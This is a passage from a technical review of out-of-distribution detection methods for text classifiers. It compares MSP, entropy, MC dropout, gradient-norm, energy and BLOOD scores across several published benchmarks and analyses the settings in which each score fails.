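| ID data | Classes | MC dropout minus MSP | MC dropout minus entropy | Gradient norm minus MSP | Energy minus MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 2 | −3.4 / −3.0 | −3.4 / −3.0 | +0.1 / 0.0 | −0.1 / −1.9 |
| Subjective or objective texts (SUBJ) | 2 | −0.3 / −0.5 | −0.3 / −0.5 | +0.4 / −0.1 | +1.2 / −7.7 |
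| News articles (AG News) | 4 | +4.0 / +2.8 | +3.8 / +2.5 | 0.0 / −0.2 | +2.8 / +3.0 |
| Questions (TREC) | 6 | −0.5 / −1.1 | −0.7 / −1.4 | −0.1 / −0.2 | +0.1 / +0.2 |
| Patents | 9 | +4.1 / +4.5 | +1.5 / +1.3 | +3.0 / −1.8 | +15.7 / +6.1 |
| Amazon reviews | 12 | +1.5 / +0.8 | +0.6 / +0.1 | −0.4 / −0.2 | +3.3 / +2.9 |
| Film genres | 15 | +5.0 / +2.8 | +3.4 / +1.9 | −0.7 / −0.5 | +11.4 / +6.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20 | +1.8 / +2.7 | +0.6 / +1.4 | −0.6 / −0.5 | +5.2 / +4.4 |
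| Average | | +1.5 / +1.1 | +0.7 / +0.3 | +0.2 / −0.4 | +5.0 / +1.7 |

MC dropout beat MSP on five datasets and lost on three. The split was the same for both encoders, so whether MC dropout helps probably depends on the dataset and not just on chance. All three losses were on datasets with six classes or fewer, but AG News has only four and showed one of the larger gains, so the number of classes can't fully explain the split.

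More than half of the average gain comes from using entropy instead of MSP. Entropy from one ordinary pass improved on MSP by 0.9 points with RoBERTa and 0.8 with ELECTRA. The 30 passes added another 0.7 and 0.3 points. Galil and colleagues saw the same pattern in their image classifiers.

Energy, which also needs just one pass, beat MC dropout in 14 of the 16 cases, all except AG News with RoBERTa and SUBJ with ELECTRA. On SUBJ, energy was 7.7 points worse than MSP, so it is not a safe replacement on every dataset. Its average gain was still larger than MC dropout's with both encoders.

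### How the differences compare with the variation between seeds

Some of these differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. With RoBERTa, the standard deviation of MSP's AUROC over the five seeds was 0.7 points on 20 Newsgroups, 2.3 on film genres and 8.5 on SUBJ. (In the appendix that gives these spreads, three column headings are out of place. The column headed MSP contains the energy results, as a comparison with the main results shows.)

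MC dropout and MSP differed by more than either score's standard deviation in nine of the 16 cases, with MC dropout better in six and worse in three. MC dropout and single-pass entropy differed by that much in only six cases. MC dropout was better on AG News, patents and film genres, all with RoBERTa, and worse on SST with both encoders and on TREC with ELECTRA. The gradient norm and MSP differed by that much only on patents with RoBERTa.

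This comparison is rough and may be too strict. All the scores for one seed come from the same trained classifier, so a bad training run tends to lower them together. On SUBJ, for example, the gradient norm varied between seeds as much as MSP did, yet their averages were only 0.4 points apart. It would be better to take the difference between the scores for each seed and use the standard deviation of those differences, but Jelenić and colleagues report the spread of each score separately.

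### Results at a fixed threshold

MC dropout looks worse on FPR95. The table shows averages over the eight datasets for the scores above and two other methods, temperature scaling and an ensemble. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant before the softmax, with the constant chosen to make the probabilities fit the labels of some ID validation texts. The ensemble combines five separately fine-tuned classifiers.

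| Score | AUROC, RoBERTa (%) | AUROC, ELECTRA (%) | FPR95, RoBERTa (%) | FPR95, ELECTRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 78.5 | 80.3 | 70.7 | 69.6 |
| Entropy | 79.3 | 81.2 | 65.9 | 65.2 |
| MC dropout, 30 passes | 80.0 | 81.5 | 66.0 | 66.1 |
| Gradient norm | 78.7 | 79.9 | 72.3 | 70.9 |
| Energy | 83.4 | 82.0 | 56.6 | 59.3 |
| Softmax with temperature scaling | 83.0 | 82.8 | 57.1 | 59.6 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 81.6 | 82.9 | 62.5 | 62.2 |

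MC dropout accepted fewer OOD sentences than MSP but slightly more than single-pass entropy, so at this threshold the 30 passes brought no average benefit over a single pass. The gradient norm was worse than MSP with both encoders.

A small drop in AUROC can hide a large rise in FPR95. On TREC, MC dropout lowered AUROC by only 0.5 points with RoBERTa and 1.1 with ELECTRA, but FPR95 rose from 19.7% to 28.2% with RoBERTa and from 12.3% to 24.6% with ELECTRA, so the ELECTRA detector let through twice as many OOD sentences. The TREC test set has 500 questions, and the threshold depends on the 25 that look least like ID data. A few unusually uncertain questions can therefore move it a long way, although FPR95 rose with both encoders.

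Temperature scaling did about as well as energy and much better than MC dropout. It requires labelled ID texts once, and then only one forward pass per text. It works by changing how much the less likely classes count. Suppose the top logit of text A is 3 above the second and 10 above the third, while the top logit of text B is 4 above both of the others. At a temperature of 1, A has an MSP of 0.953 and B has 0.965, so A looks slightly more like an OOD input. At a temperature of 4, the values are 0.643 and 0.576, and the order switches because the third class now matters. With two classes there is no third logit, so temperature can't change the order. On the two-class datasets, temperature scaling's AUROCs were within 0.3 points of MSP's.

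The ensemble's modest results may help explain those of MC dropout. The ensemble's five members started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting values of the output layer and the randomness of training. Jelenić and colleagues suggest that this is why the ensemble gained less than those in earlier work, whose members started from entirely random weights. Dropout passes have even more in common, since they all use a single set of trained weights. If five separately trained models disagree too little to help much, applying random dropout masks to one of them is unlikely to do better.

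### Why the gradient norm followed MSP

The gradient norm was within half a point of MSP's AUROC in 12 of the 16 cases. Jelenić and colleagues don't specify whether they took the gradient for the penultimate layer's weights or for its activations, but the reason for the close match is probably the same either way. With the predicted class $c$ as the target, the gradient is

$$\nabla(-\log p_c) = \sum_{k\neq c} p_k\,\nabla(z_k - z_c)$$

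The probabilities in this sum add up to 1 − MSP. Taking that out as a factor leaves a weighted average of the gradients of the logit gaps, written here as $\bar g$:

$$\|\nabla(-\log p_c)\| = (1-\text{MSP})\,\|\bar g\|$$

This holds at every layer. A fine-tuned classifier is often very confident, so 1 − MSP can vary widely between texts. It is 0.01 for a text with an MSP of 0.99 and 0.001 for one with 0.999. To reverse the order of these two texts, $\|\bar g\|$ would have to be more than ten times as large for the second. If $\|\bar g\|$ usually varies much less than that, the gradient norm ranks most texts as MSP does, and the backward pass has little effect on the result.

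The two largest differences were on patents, a gain of 3.0 points with RoBERTa and a loss of 1.8 with ELECTRA. The patent classifiers were the least accurate of the eight, with an F1 score of about 64%. They were probably unsure about many texts, so 1 − MSP would vary less and $\|\bar g\|$ could have more influence. But one difference was a gain and the other a loss, so these results give no reason to expect that influence to help.

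### Derivatives between layers

Jelenić and colleagues also proposed BLOOD (Between Layer Out-Of-Distribution detection), which measures how sharply one layer's output responds to small changes in the output of the layer below. Gradient-norm scores instead use derivatives with respect to the model's weights. They expect training to make the response between layers smoother for ID texts and leave it mostly unchanged for OOD texts.

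The derivatives between two layers form a matrix $J$, the Jacobian, with an entry for every pair of input and output numbers. The score is the sum of the squares of all the entries. Computing them one by one would be slow, so BLOOD estimates the sum from random vectors $v$ and $w$ whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(w^\top J v)^2\right] = \sum_{i,j} J_{ij}^2$$

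Squaring $w^\top J v$ produces the squared entries of $J$ plus products of different entries, which average to zero. Jelenić and colleagues averaged over 50 pairs of random vectors.

BLOOD, applied to the step into the last layer, had an average AUROC of 80.6% with RoBERTa, almost three points below energy, and 87.0% with ELECTRA, five points above it. It beat MSP by a statistically significant margin on three datasets with RoBERTa and six with ELECTRA. Its results also varied a lot between seeds, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points on SST with RoBERTa. These results suggest that the internals of a text encoder can contain useful information about OOD inputs that the norm of the loss gradient mostly doesn't capture.

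### GradNorm on twelve test sets

Baran and colleagues tested the last-layer version of GradNorm, not the predicted-class score. Besides the RoBERTa classifier for seven HuffPost topics, they trained a classifier on each of three parts of 20 Newsgroups (computers, politics and sports), using posts from the other two parts as OOD data. They trained every classifier with five seeds and used the settings recommended in each method's original paper without tuning them. They did not test MC dropout or entropy.

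The table gives AUROC in percent, with the standard deviation over seeds. The foreign-language set contains texts in nine languages that use the Latin alphabet.

| ID data | OOD data | MSP | GradNorm | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | Other headline topics | 74.2 ± 0.3 | 77.2 ± 0.5 | 77.6 ± 0.4 |
| Headlines | Tweets | 74.8 ± 2.4 | 81.8 ± 2.7 | 84.8 ± 1.9 |
| Headlines | IMDB film reviews | 96.6 ± 3.1 | 99.0 ± 1.1 | 99.6 ± 0.5 |
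| Headlines | SST-2 film-review sentences | 84.2 ± 3.3 | 90.8 ± 2.2 | 92.6 ± 2.6 |
| Headlines | Yelp business reviews | 95.3 ± 1.5 | 97.8 ± 0.8 | 98.6 ± 0.7 |
| Headlines | Foreign languages | 95.1 ± 1.9 | 97.8 ± 0.7 | 98.7 ± 0.6 |
| Computers | Politics | 91.5 ± 1.9 | 95.5 ± 0.9 | 96.3 ± 1.1 |
| Computers | Sports | 89.8 ± 2.7 | 94.1 ± 1.6 | 94.9 ± 1.6 |
| Politics | Computers | 94.4 ± 0.8 | 95.5 ± 0.7 | 96.0 ± 0.6 |
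| Politics | Sports | 91.4 ± 1.1 | 92.9 ± 1.0 | 93.4 ± 0.9 |
| Sports | Computers | 95.7 ± 0.6 | 96.8 ± 0.5 | 97.0 ± 0.9 |
| Sports | Politics | 95.3 ± 0.2 | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 96.5 ± 0.6 |

GradNorm beat MSP on all twelve test sets, by an average of 4.0 points for the headline classifier and 2.2 for the newsgroup classifiers. Every gain except the one on IMDB was larger than the standard deviation of either score. Energy had larger average gains over MSP, of 5.3 and 2.7 points.

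Energy outperformed GradNorm in all twelve comparisons, by 0.1 to 3.0 points, but its lead was often smaller than the variation between seeds. The comparisons are also not all independent, because six of them used the same headline classifiers. Still, energy needs no more computation than last-layer GradNorm, so these results give no reason to prefer GradNorm.

The IMDB and Yelp reviews may have been easy to detect partly because they are long. IMDB reviews average 231 words and Yelp reviews 133, while the headlines average ten. SST-2 sentences are also about films but are about as short as the headlines. They were much harder to detect with MSP than the IMDB reviews, and they left more room for GradNorm to improve. The AUROC of 99% for IMDB may therefore be a poor guide to how well GradNorm would detect short texts on an unfamiliar subject, such as recipe titles.

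GradNorm's gains over MSP were largest for the least accurate newsgroup classifier. This was the computer classifier, with 89.2% accuracy, where GradNorm gained 4.0 and 4.3 points. For the politics and sports classifiers, which were 94.7% and 97.5% accurate, the gains were between 1.1 and 1.5 points. MSP also performed worse on average for the computer classifier, so there was more room for improvement.

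### Why the two gradient scores gave different results

GradNorm's four-point gain doesn't contradict the near-zero gain for the predicted-class norm, because the two benchmarks tested different scores. Both scores depend on the model's confidence and on the size of its features or internal gradients, but they weight these two factors differently.

Suppose the seven-class headline classifier gives one text an MSP of 0.99 and another 0.999. At the last layer, GradNorm multiplies the size of the features by a number proportional to MSP − 1/7, which is 0.847 for the first text and 0.856 for the second. These differ by about 1%, so if the first text's features are 2% larger, it gets the higher GradNorm score. For the predicted-class score, the corresponding numbers are 0.01 and 0.001, so a small difference in feature size doesn't change the order.

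In a very confident classifier, GradNorm therefore ranks texts largely by the size of their features, while the predicted-class norm ranks them largely by MSP. On the headline and newsgroup data, the ID texts probably had larger features than the OOD texts. This would also explain why energy outperformed MSP. For a confident prediction, the energy is close to the negative of the largest logit, and larger features tend to make that logit larger.

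Differences between the datasets are a less likely explanation. With RoBERTa, energy outperformed MSP by an average of 5.0 points in the experiments by Jelenić and colleagues and by 5.3 for the headline classifier of Baran and colleagues. The logits of both sets of classifiers therefore seem to have contained useful information that MSP missed, and the predicted-class norm did not capture it. A direct test would compute both gradient scores on the same classifiers.

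### New topics that resemble known ones

The gains were smaller or absent when the new classes were close to the known ones. To test semantic shift, Jelenić and colleagues trained on the even-numbered classes of 20 Newsgroups and used the odd-numbered ones as OOD data. In the usual alphabetical order, this splits neighbouring groups such as baseball and hockey, with one in the training data and the other in the OOD data.

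| Score | AUROC, RoBERTa (%) | AUROC, ELECTRA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 69.5 | 63.2 |
| Entropy | 69.5 | 63.1 |
| MC dropout, 30 passes | 68.3 | 62.1 |
| Gradient norm | 69.4 | 63.2 |
| Energy | 69.4 | 60.9 |

MC dropout scored about a point below MSP with both encoders, and the gradient norm was within 0.1 points of MSP. BLOOD also did worse than MSP, at 61.6% with RoBERTa and 62.5% with ELECTRA. Energy, which had been the best simple score against general sentences, did not improve on MSP with RoBERTa and was more than two points worse with ELECTRA.

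Baran and colleagues used the same collection but reached AUROCs of 90% to 96% with MSP. Their split is much easier, because a classifier for sports posts has to reject posts about politics or computers, not posts about another sport. "Semantic shift on 20 Newsgroups" can therefore mean either of two different tasks. For a publisher whose sports classifier covers football and tennis, the even-odd split might better indicate how well the classifier would detect stories about hockey.

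In *kFolden*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) built another version of the 20 Newsgroups test. They labelled posts with six broad subjects, trained on 11 of the 20 groups and used the other nine as OOD data. They call this a non-semantic shift because the six labels stay the same, although the OOD posts cover unfamiliar topics. MC dropout raised RoBERTa's AUROC from 57.4% to 57.7% and its accuracy on ID posts from 83.4% to 85.1%.

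These figures deserve little weight because some of the published results for this test contradict each other. In the table by Li and colleagues, a distance-based version of RoBERTa rejects 61.98% of OOD posts while accepting 95% of ID posts. Its AUROC must therefore be at least 0.6198 × 0.95, or 58.9%, but the table lists it as 58.2%.

### MC dropout in BERT and in a smaller network

Hu and Khan (2021), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification*, compared MC dropout with MSP in BERT and in a two-layer gated recurrent unit (GRU) network. The GRU is an older, smaller type of network that processes text one word at a time and has no general pretraining. Hu and Khan trained each network on three datasets and tested it on five OOD sets: short statements from SNLI, IMDB film reviews, image captions, sentences from a translation test set, and Yelp reviews. The table gives average AUROC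 over the five sets.

| Network | ID data | MSP (%) | MC dropout, 10 passes (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 20 Newsgroups | 82.0 | 86.6 | +4.7 |
| GRU | TREC questions | 81.4 | 84.3 | +2.9 |
| GRU | SST film reviews | 61.8 | 63.1 | +1.2 |
| BERT | 20 Newsgroups | 91.8 | 90.1 | −1.7 |
| BERT | TREC questions | 63.5 | 64.5 | +1.0 |
| BERT | SST film reviews | 75.6 | 73.8 | −1.8 |

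MC dropout helped the GRU on all three datasets but made BERT worse on two. For SST, IMDB and Yelp are closer to a background shift than to far-OOD data. Leaving them out changes the result little. The GRU then gains 0.8 points on average, and BERT loses 1.9.

BERT's gain on TREC is less encouraging than it looks, because most of it came from the SNLI statements and the image captions, where both scores did worse than chance. On the captions, MC dropout raised AUROC from 32.3% to 34.6%. BERT was usually more confident about a caption than about a genuine question, and the ten dropout passes barely changed that. The difficulty also depends on the version of the task. Jelenić and colleagues, who used six question classes instead of Hu and Khan's 50, had MSP scores above 96% on TREC.

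The GRU gains may not come from the repeated passes alone, because the two scores come from different trained networks. The basic GRU was trained for five rounds and the one with dropout for ten, to bring it to the same accuracy. Training with dropout can change how confident a network is, so part of the gain might remain if dropout were off at test time. Hu and Khan don't report the variation between seeds.

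Their choice of score may have weakened MC dropout's results. They describe it as the average maximum softmax probability (MSP) over ten passes. If they took the top probability on each pass and then averaged, the score ignores whether the passes agree on a class. A recipe that half the passes label "sport" and half "business", each with 95% confidence, would score 0.95, the same as a text that every pass labels "sport" with 95% confidence. Averaging the class probabilities before taking the top one would give the recipe about 0.5. BERT's results might have been better with the entropy of the averaged probabilities.

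Even with that statistic, Jelenić and colleagues found an average gain over MSP of little more than a point. The 4.1-point gain for BERT on the CLINC dialogue data is at the upper end of the results for pretrained encoders.

### Holding out one class

In *Predictive Uncertainty for Probabilistic Novelty Detection in Text Classification*, Van Landeghem, Blaschko and colleagues (2020) tested several dropout statistics on one kind of network, a small convolutional network that looks for short sequences of words. They used a dropout rate of 0.5 and ten passes. In each dataset, they removed one class from training and treated its texts as OOD. The removed classes were neutral tweets, films rated 5 out of 10, and Reuters stories about company acquisitions.

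The table shows the correlation between each score and whether a text belonged to the removed class. A value of 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The table omits the signs, which depend on whether a score measures confidence or uncertainty.

| Score | Tweets | Film ratings | Reuters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, one pass | 0.142 | 0.133 | 0.607 |
| MSP, MC dropout | 0.134 | 0.130 | 0.527 |
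| Entropy, one pass | 0.159 | 0.164 | 0.637 |
| Entropy, MC dropout | 0.157 | 0.147 | 0.573 |
| Variance between passes | 0.073 | 0.005 | 0.003 |

MC dropout made both MSP and entropy worse detectors on all three datasets. The variance between passes was almost unrelated to novelty on film ratings and Reuters, although in theory it should be the best indicator of missing training data. Van Landeghem and colleagues conclude that scores based on MC dropout underestimate uncertainty for new classes.

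The variance result is not stable, though. Also training the network to predict the amount of noise in its own logits raised the correlation for variance on Reuters from 0.003 to 0.464, still well below the correlation for entropy from one ordinary pass.

The tweets and film ratings are also poor tests of unfamiliar text. A neutral tweet lies between the positive and negative ones, and a film rated 5 lies between those rated 4 and 6, so these texts should be more ambiguous than unfamiliar to the network. This favours entropy and MSP, which respond to ambiguity. Reuters is a fairer test because company acquisitions are a separate subject. MC dropout lost the most there.

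Correlations can't be converted directly into AUROC because they depend on how common the OOD texts are and on the shape of each score's distribution. They can still be compared within a dataset, where the mix of texts is the same for every score. In these comparisons, switching from MSP to entropy helped on all three datasets and required no extra passes. Adding the passes brought no improvement on any dataset.

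## Shifts on which the scores fail

MC dropout and gradient norms do worse than MSP on some shifts, and worse than chance on a few, despite their average gains on these benchmarks. These failures have different causes, so each needs to be checked separately.

### More confident on the new source

Jelenić and colleagues tested background shift with SST film-review sentences as ID data and Yelp business reviews as OOD data. Both datasets have the same two classes, positive and negative.

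| Score | AUROC, RoBERTa (%) | AUROC, ELECTRA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 54.3 | 43.0 |
| MC dropout, 30 passes | 48.2 | 38.0 |
| Gradient norm | 54.3 | 42.8 |
| Energy | 50.2 | 38.7 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 49.1 | 41.3 |
| BLOOD | 62.7 | 59.4 |

An AUROC of 38% means that in 62% of pairs the Yelp review had a lower uncertainty score than the SST sentence. The classifiers were more confident about the Yelp reviews because those were easier to classify. RoBERTa had an F1 score of 87.7% on SST and 94.1% on Yelp, and ELECTRA had 88.6% and 95.1%. Jelenić and colleagues suspect that the longer Yelp texts contain more clues to their sentiment.

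MC dropout did 5 to 6 points worse than MSP, which may also be because of length. The prediction for a short sentence can depend on one or two words, so dropping some units may change it, whereas a long review tends to repeat its verdict. The extra disagreement between dropout passes would then fall mostly on the ID sentences. The ensemble also did worse than MSP, so the problem is not specific to dropout.

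With the threshold set to accept 95% of SST sentences, MSP accepted 95.3% of Yelp reviews with RoBERTa and 96.3% with ELECTRA. If the input changed from sentences from film reviews to restaurant reviews, the share of flagged texts would therefore fall slightly, from 5% to 4.7% or 3.7%, and someone monitoring the detector would notice nothing unusual.

Reversing the score is not a solution. It would raise ELECTRA's MC dropout result on Yelp from 38.0% to 62.0% but lower it from 70.8% to 29.2% on general sentences from the One Billion Word Benchmark.

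A better check is to label a few hundred texts from the new source and compare both accuracy and median confidence with those on the ID test set. If both are higher, the detector is missing the shift, but the classifier still labels the new texts accurately. High confidence with low accuracy is dangerous. Cutting the new texts to the length of the ID texts and scoring them again shows how much of the confidence comes from length.

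Results from Baran and colleagues suggest that text length only partly explains when the scores fail. With a classifier trained on long Yelp reviews, MSP had an AUROC of 91.6% on short SST-2 texts but only 79.5% on long IMDB reviews. But with a classifier trained on SST-2, MSP did better on IMDB (83.2%) than on Yelp (75.7%), although the IMDB reviews are longer.

The two papers may also have used different versions of SST, which could help explain why their MSP results for Yelp are 21 points apart. Jelenić and colleagues used 2,210 test sentences, the size of the full SST test set, which includes 389 neutral sentences. If they kept these, they had to count each one as positive or negative, which would make the ID data harder. Baran and colleagues used 68,221 texts in total, which matches the labelled part of a common SST-2 release that consists largely of phrases cut from longer sentences.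 Overlapping phrases could then have ended up in both the training and test sets, making the ID data easier. Both effects would push the results apart in the direction observed.

### GradNorm on sentiment data

In the benchmark by Baran and colleagues, GradNorm beat MSP on every test set used with the topic classifiers. On sentiment data it scored below MSP in all six comparisons, by an average of 9.7 AUROC points.

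| ID data | OOD data | AUROC: MSP | AUROC: energy | AUROC: GradNorm | FPR95: MSP | FPR95: GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | SST-2 | 85.3 | 84.3 | 77.8 | 65.6 | 67.3 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 76.0 | 74.9 | 66.2 | 92.3 | 93.3 |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 83.2 | 82.7 | 70.3 | 77.7 | 81.8 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 75.7 | 75.0 | 61.3 | 84.5 | 87.6 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 79.5 | 79.2 | 71.7 | 83.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 91.6 | 91.5 | 86.1 | 58.4 | 66.7 |

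The likely cause is the feature norm $U$. With two classes, last-layer GradNorm equals $2U(\text{MSP} - 0.5)$. Without $U$, it would rank texts exactly as MSP does, so any difference in AUROC between the two scores must come from $U$, which largely determines the ranking among confident predictions.

The FPR95 results fit this explanation. GradNorm was only 3.6 points worse than MSP on average, because FPR95 depends on a threshold among the least certain ID texts. A text with an MSP of 0.6 has an output factor of 0.1, so its feature norm would have to be about five times that of a confident text to compensate. $U$ therefore worsens the ranking mostly among confident texts, which affect AUROC more than FPR95.

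This does not prove that the OOD reviews had larger features, because multiplying by $U$ would add noise and pull the AUROC towards 50% even if $U$ were unrelated to whether a text is OOD.

Energy stayed within about a point of MSP on all six pairs, so the overall level of the logits was not the problem. $U$ can behave differently because it counts every feature equally, including those that the output layer gives almost no weight. Some of these features may respond to length or subject matter instead of sentiment.

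For an encoder such as RoBERTa, "feature size" can also be a misleading name for $U$. The encoder ends with layer normalisation, which gives each vector's entries a fixed spread before applying learned scaling. If the classification layer receives this vector directly, $U$ depends largely on how evenly the values are distributed. For example, (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have an L2 norm of 2, but their L1 norms are 2 and 4.

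The diagnosis assumes that the code computed the gradient of a single output layer. Baran and colleagues describe the classification head as a fully connected layer and say that GradNorm used its gradients, but they don't specify the norm. The argument also holds for the L2 norm, because it splits into a feature factor and an output factor in the same way. It would not hold if the head had a second trainable layer and the score included that layer's gradient.

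Anyone who sees GradNorm fall below MSP can test this by computing the AUROCs of $U$, $V$ and $UV$ on the same texts. With two classes, the AUROC of $V$ should match that of MSP apart from rounding. If it doesn't, there is a mistake in the code. An AUROC below 50% for $U$ means OOD texts tend to have larger feature norms, and a value near 50% means $U$ is mostly adding noise. The GradNorm score should equal $UV/C$, or $(U+1)V/C$ if the code includes the gradient of the output layer's bias terms.

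Software names are another source of error. In pytorch-ood, a Python library of OOD detectors, the class documented in *GradNormKL* computes the score from Huang and colleagues, with the sign reversed so that high values indicate OOD inputs. The library's GradNorm class uses a different method, described in *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gradnorm*. It adds up squared L2 norms over the network's layers, a simplification of a method that originally trained a detector on labelled ID and OOD examples. Results from the GradNorm class therefore can't be used to evaluate last-layer GradNorm.

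### Ambiguous ID texts

A detector can also fail because the ID texts are hard to classify. The patent data that Jelenić and colleagues used has nine classes, including physics, electricity and a general one for new or cross-sectional technology. A patent for a new electrical sensor might fit all three. RoBERTa's F1 score on this task was 64.2%, and it rose to 93.5% when they kept only the human necessities and physics classes.

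They made similar two-class versions of the Amazon reviews (groceries and baby products) and film genres (drama and documentary), then trained new classifiers. Each cell in the table gives the AUROC with all classes, followed by the AUROC with two classes.

| ID data | Encoder | MSP | MC dropout | Gradient norm | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | RoBERTa | 70.2 → 89.7 | 74.3 → 88.9 | 73.1 → 89.8 | 85.8 → 88.2 |
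| Patents | ELECTRA | 78.6 → 93.2 | 83.0 → 92.6 | 76.8 → 93.2 | 84.6 → 92.5 |
| Amazon reviews | RoBERTa | 89.1 → 93.3 | 90.6 → 93.3 | 88.7 → 93.6 | 92.4 → 94.3 |
| Amazon reviews | ELECTRA | 87.7 → 96.2 | 88.5 → 95.5 | 87.5 → 96.1 | 90.6 → 93.8 |
| Film genres | RoBERTa | 75.0 → 78.1 | 80.0 → 82.6 | 74.3 → 78.3 | 86.5 → 85.4 |
| Film genres | ELECTRA | 73.8 → 88.0 | 76.7 → 88.6 | 73.4 → 88.1 | 80.4 → 85.1 |

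Ambiguous ID texts can keep a detector from rejecting OOD texts. Suppose 80 ID texts have an MSP of 0.95, another 20 ambiguous ones have 0.5, and every OOD text has 0.7. MSP then has an AUROC of 80%. To accept 95% of the ID texts, the threshold has to drop to 0.5, so the detector accepts every OOD text. If only two of the ambiguous texts remain and the OOD scores stay the same, the ambiguous texts make up 2.4% of the ID data. The threshold can then rise to 0.95, and the detector rejects every OOD text.

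Energy changed less than MSP in every row, and its average advantage over MSP fell from 7.7 points to 0.1. This supports the ambiguity explanation. Energy can separate ambiguous ID texts from unfamiliar texts with the same softmax probabilities if the ID texts have higher logits overall. With most of the ambiguous texts removed, MSP makes fewer errors that Energy can correct.

To look for ambiguity, Jelenić and colleagues tracked the probability of each text's correct label during training. Texts for which this probability keeps changing are likely to be ambiguous, and the two-class versions had fewer of them. BLOOD got worse on five of the six simplified tasks, falling from 96.7% to 71.7% on patents with ELECTRA, so removing classes does not help every method detect OOD sentences. Ambiguity also can't explain everything, since MSP gained only 3 points for film genres with RoBERTa although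 F1 rose from 71.0% to 93.4%.

MC dropout does not solve this problem when its score is the entropy of the mean, because ambiguous texts have high entropy too. Its average lead over MSP was 3.1 points with all classes and 0.5 points with two. At a fixed threshold, it also improved less than one would expect from its AUROC. For example, on patents with RoBERTa, its FPR95 fell only from 68.8% to 66.7%, while MSP's fell from 80.8% to 55.5%.

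Mutual information can be higher for an ambiguous text than for a confident one, even when their logits are equally stable. In principle it should help, since it is zero for a text that gets the same even split on every pass. But dropout also changes the logits of ambiguous texts, and the softmax is most sensitive when two classes are nearly tied. If the gap between two logits is 0.5 on half the passes and −0.5 on the other half, the mutual information is 0.030. That is 14 times as high as for a confident text whose gap varies by the same amount around 4, which scores only 0.002.

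Mutual information may therefore reduce the effect of ambiguity but is unlikely to remove it. Jelenić and colleagues did not test mutual information, and doubt that probabilistic scores such as MC dropout can reliably separate the two kinds of uncertainty. In Van Landeghem and colleagues' experiments, the variance between passes, a similar measure of disagreement, was almost useless on two of the three datasets.

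In use, this failure produces false alarms on ordinary texts that fall between two known classes. A publisher might get many of them on stories about football clubs' finances. To confirm the cause, the publisher can add together the probabilities within each pair of classes that the model confuses most and recompute the AUROC, without retraining. If the AUROC improves a lot, the overlap between classes was making OOD texts hard to detect, and merging those classes or allowing two labels per text may help more than running dropout passes.

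### Scrambled headlines

Baran and colleagues created nonsense headlines by pooling the words from all the headlines in a category and drawing from them at random, keeping each headline's word count. A person would reject these headlines at once. They tested the classifier trained on seven HuffPost topics on them.

| OOD data | MSP | GradNorm | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled headlines, known topics | 59.0 | 60.5 | 60.1 |
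| Real headlines, unfamiliar topics | 74.2 | 77.2 | 77.6 |
| Scrambled headlines, unfamiliar topics | 80.5 | 85.0 | 84.9 |

The scores detected scrambled headlines on known topics only slightly better than chance. At the usual threshold, the detector still accepted 91.3% of them with MSP and 88.8% with GradNorm. Scrambling also made headlines on unfamiliar topics easier to detect, by 6 to 8 points. The scores respond to scrambling, but much less than to unfamiliar vocabulary.

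Baran and colleagues conclude that pretrained models still tend to treat a text as a bag of words when they classify it. This is less surprising given the training task. A headline made of "coach", "season", "wins" and "injury" is clearly about sport in any order, so there is little need for a topic classifier to learn whether it makes sense. In this respect, scrambling is an extreme background shift, because it keeps the words that indicate the class and destroys everything else.

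These headlines mix words from different stories, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of word order. Shuffling the words within each headline would isolate it. Baran and colleagues did not test MC dropout. Predictions might vary more between dropout passes on nonsense headlines, but if every pass relies on the same topic words, the predictions will probably be similar.

A publisher could encounter this failure when a scanner merges two newspaper columns, or when a web scraper collects a list of keywords instead of an article. The classifier would assign a topic with its usual confidence. To test for this, a team can shuffle the words in a thousand of its validation texts, then measure the AUROC for the shuffled texts against the originals and the share of predicted labels that stay the same. If the AUROC is near 50% and most labels don't change, the team needs a separate check for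 garbled text.

### When all the dropout passes agree

Ulmer and Cinà (2020) prove in *Know Your Limits* that, for a common type of network, disagreement between dropout passes need not keep growing as inputs move away from the training data. Under certain conditions, MSP, entropy, the variance between passes and mutual information all settle at fixed values.

The proof is about networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides its input space into a finite number of regions. Within each region, the logits are a linear function of the input $x$:

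$$z = Ax + b$$

Now let one input feature, $x_d$, grow without limit while the others stay fixed. The input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the logits of classes $c$ and $k$ is

$$z_c - z_k = (A_{cd} - A_{kd})\,x_d + \text{constant}$$

If the two slopes differ, this gap grows without limit and the softmax gives one class a negligible probability. If all the classes have different slopes, the probability of a single class approaches 1. The same happens on each dropout pass, because each mask produces a ReLU network with its own $A$ and $b$.

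Suppose there are two classes, and the gap between their logits is $x_d + 1$ on one pass and $0.5x_d + 1$ on another. At $x_d = 1$, the gaps are 2 and 1.5, and the softmax gives the predicted class probabilities of 0.881 and 0.818. At $x_d = 10$, the gaps are 11 and 6, which are much further apart, but the softmax gives probabilities of 0.99998 and 0.9975, which are closer together.

The limiting uncertainty score depends on whether the dropout passes agree. Once each pass assigns all its probability to a single class, the average entropy of the passes is zero, and mutual information equals the entropy of their votes. If all 30 passes vote for the same class, mutual information is 0 and the detector does not flag the input. If 27 vote for one class and 3 for another, it is 0.325, which may be enough to flag the input. The theorem therefore shows that these scores stop increasing, but not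 that they always miss distant inputs.

Ulmer and Cinà illustrate this with two-dimensional points that form two interlocking crescents. A single network, MC dropout and an ordinary ensemble all had large regions of constant uncertainty that extended far beyond the data. These regions were less apparent in an ensemble trained to make its members more diverse. Uncertainty measured by mutual information was at least lowest around the training data, as it should be.

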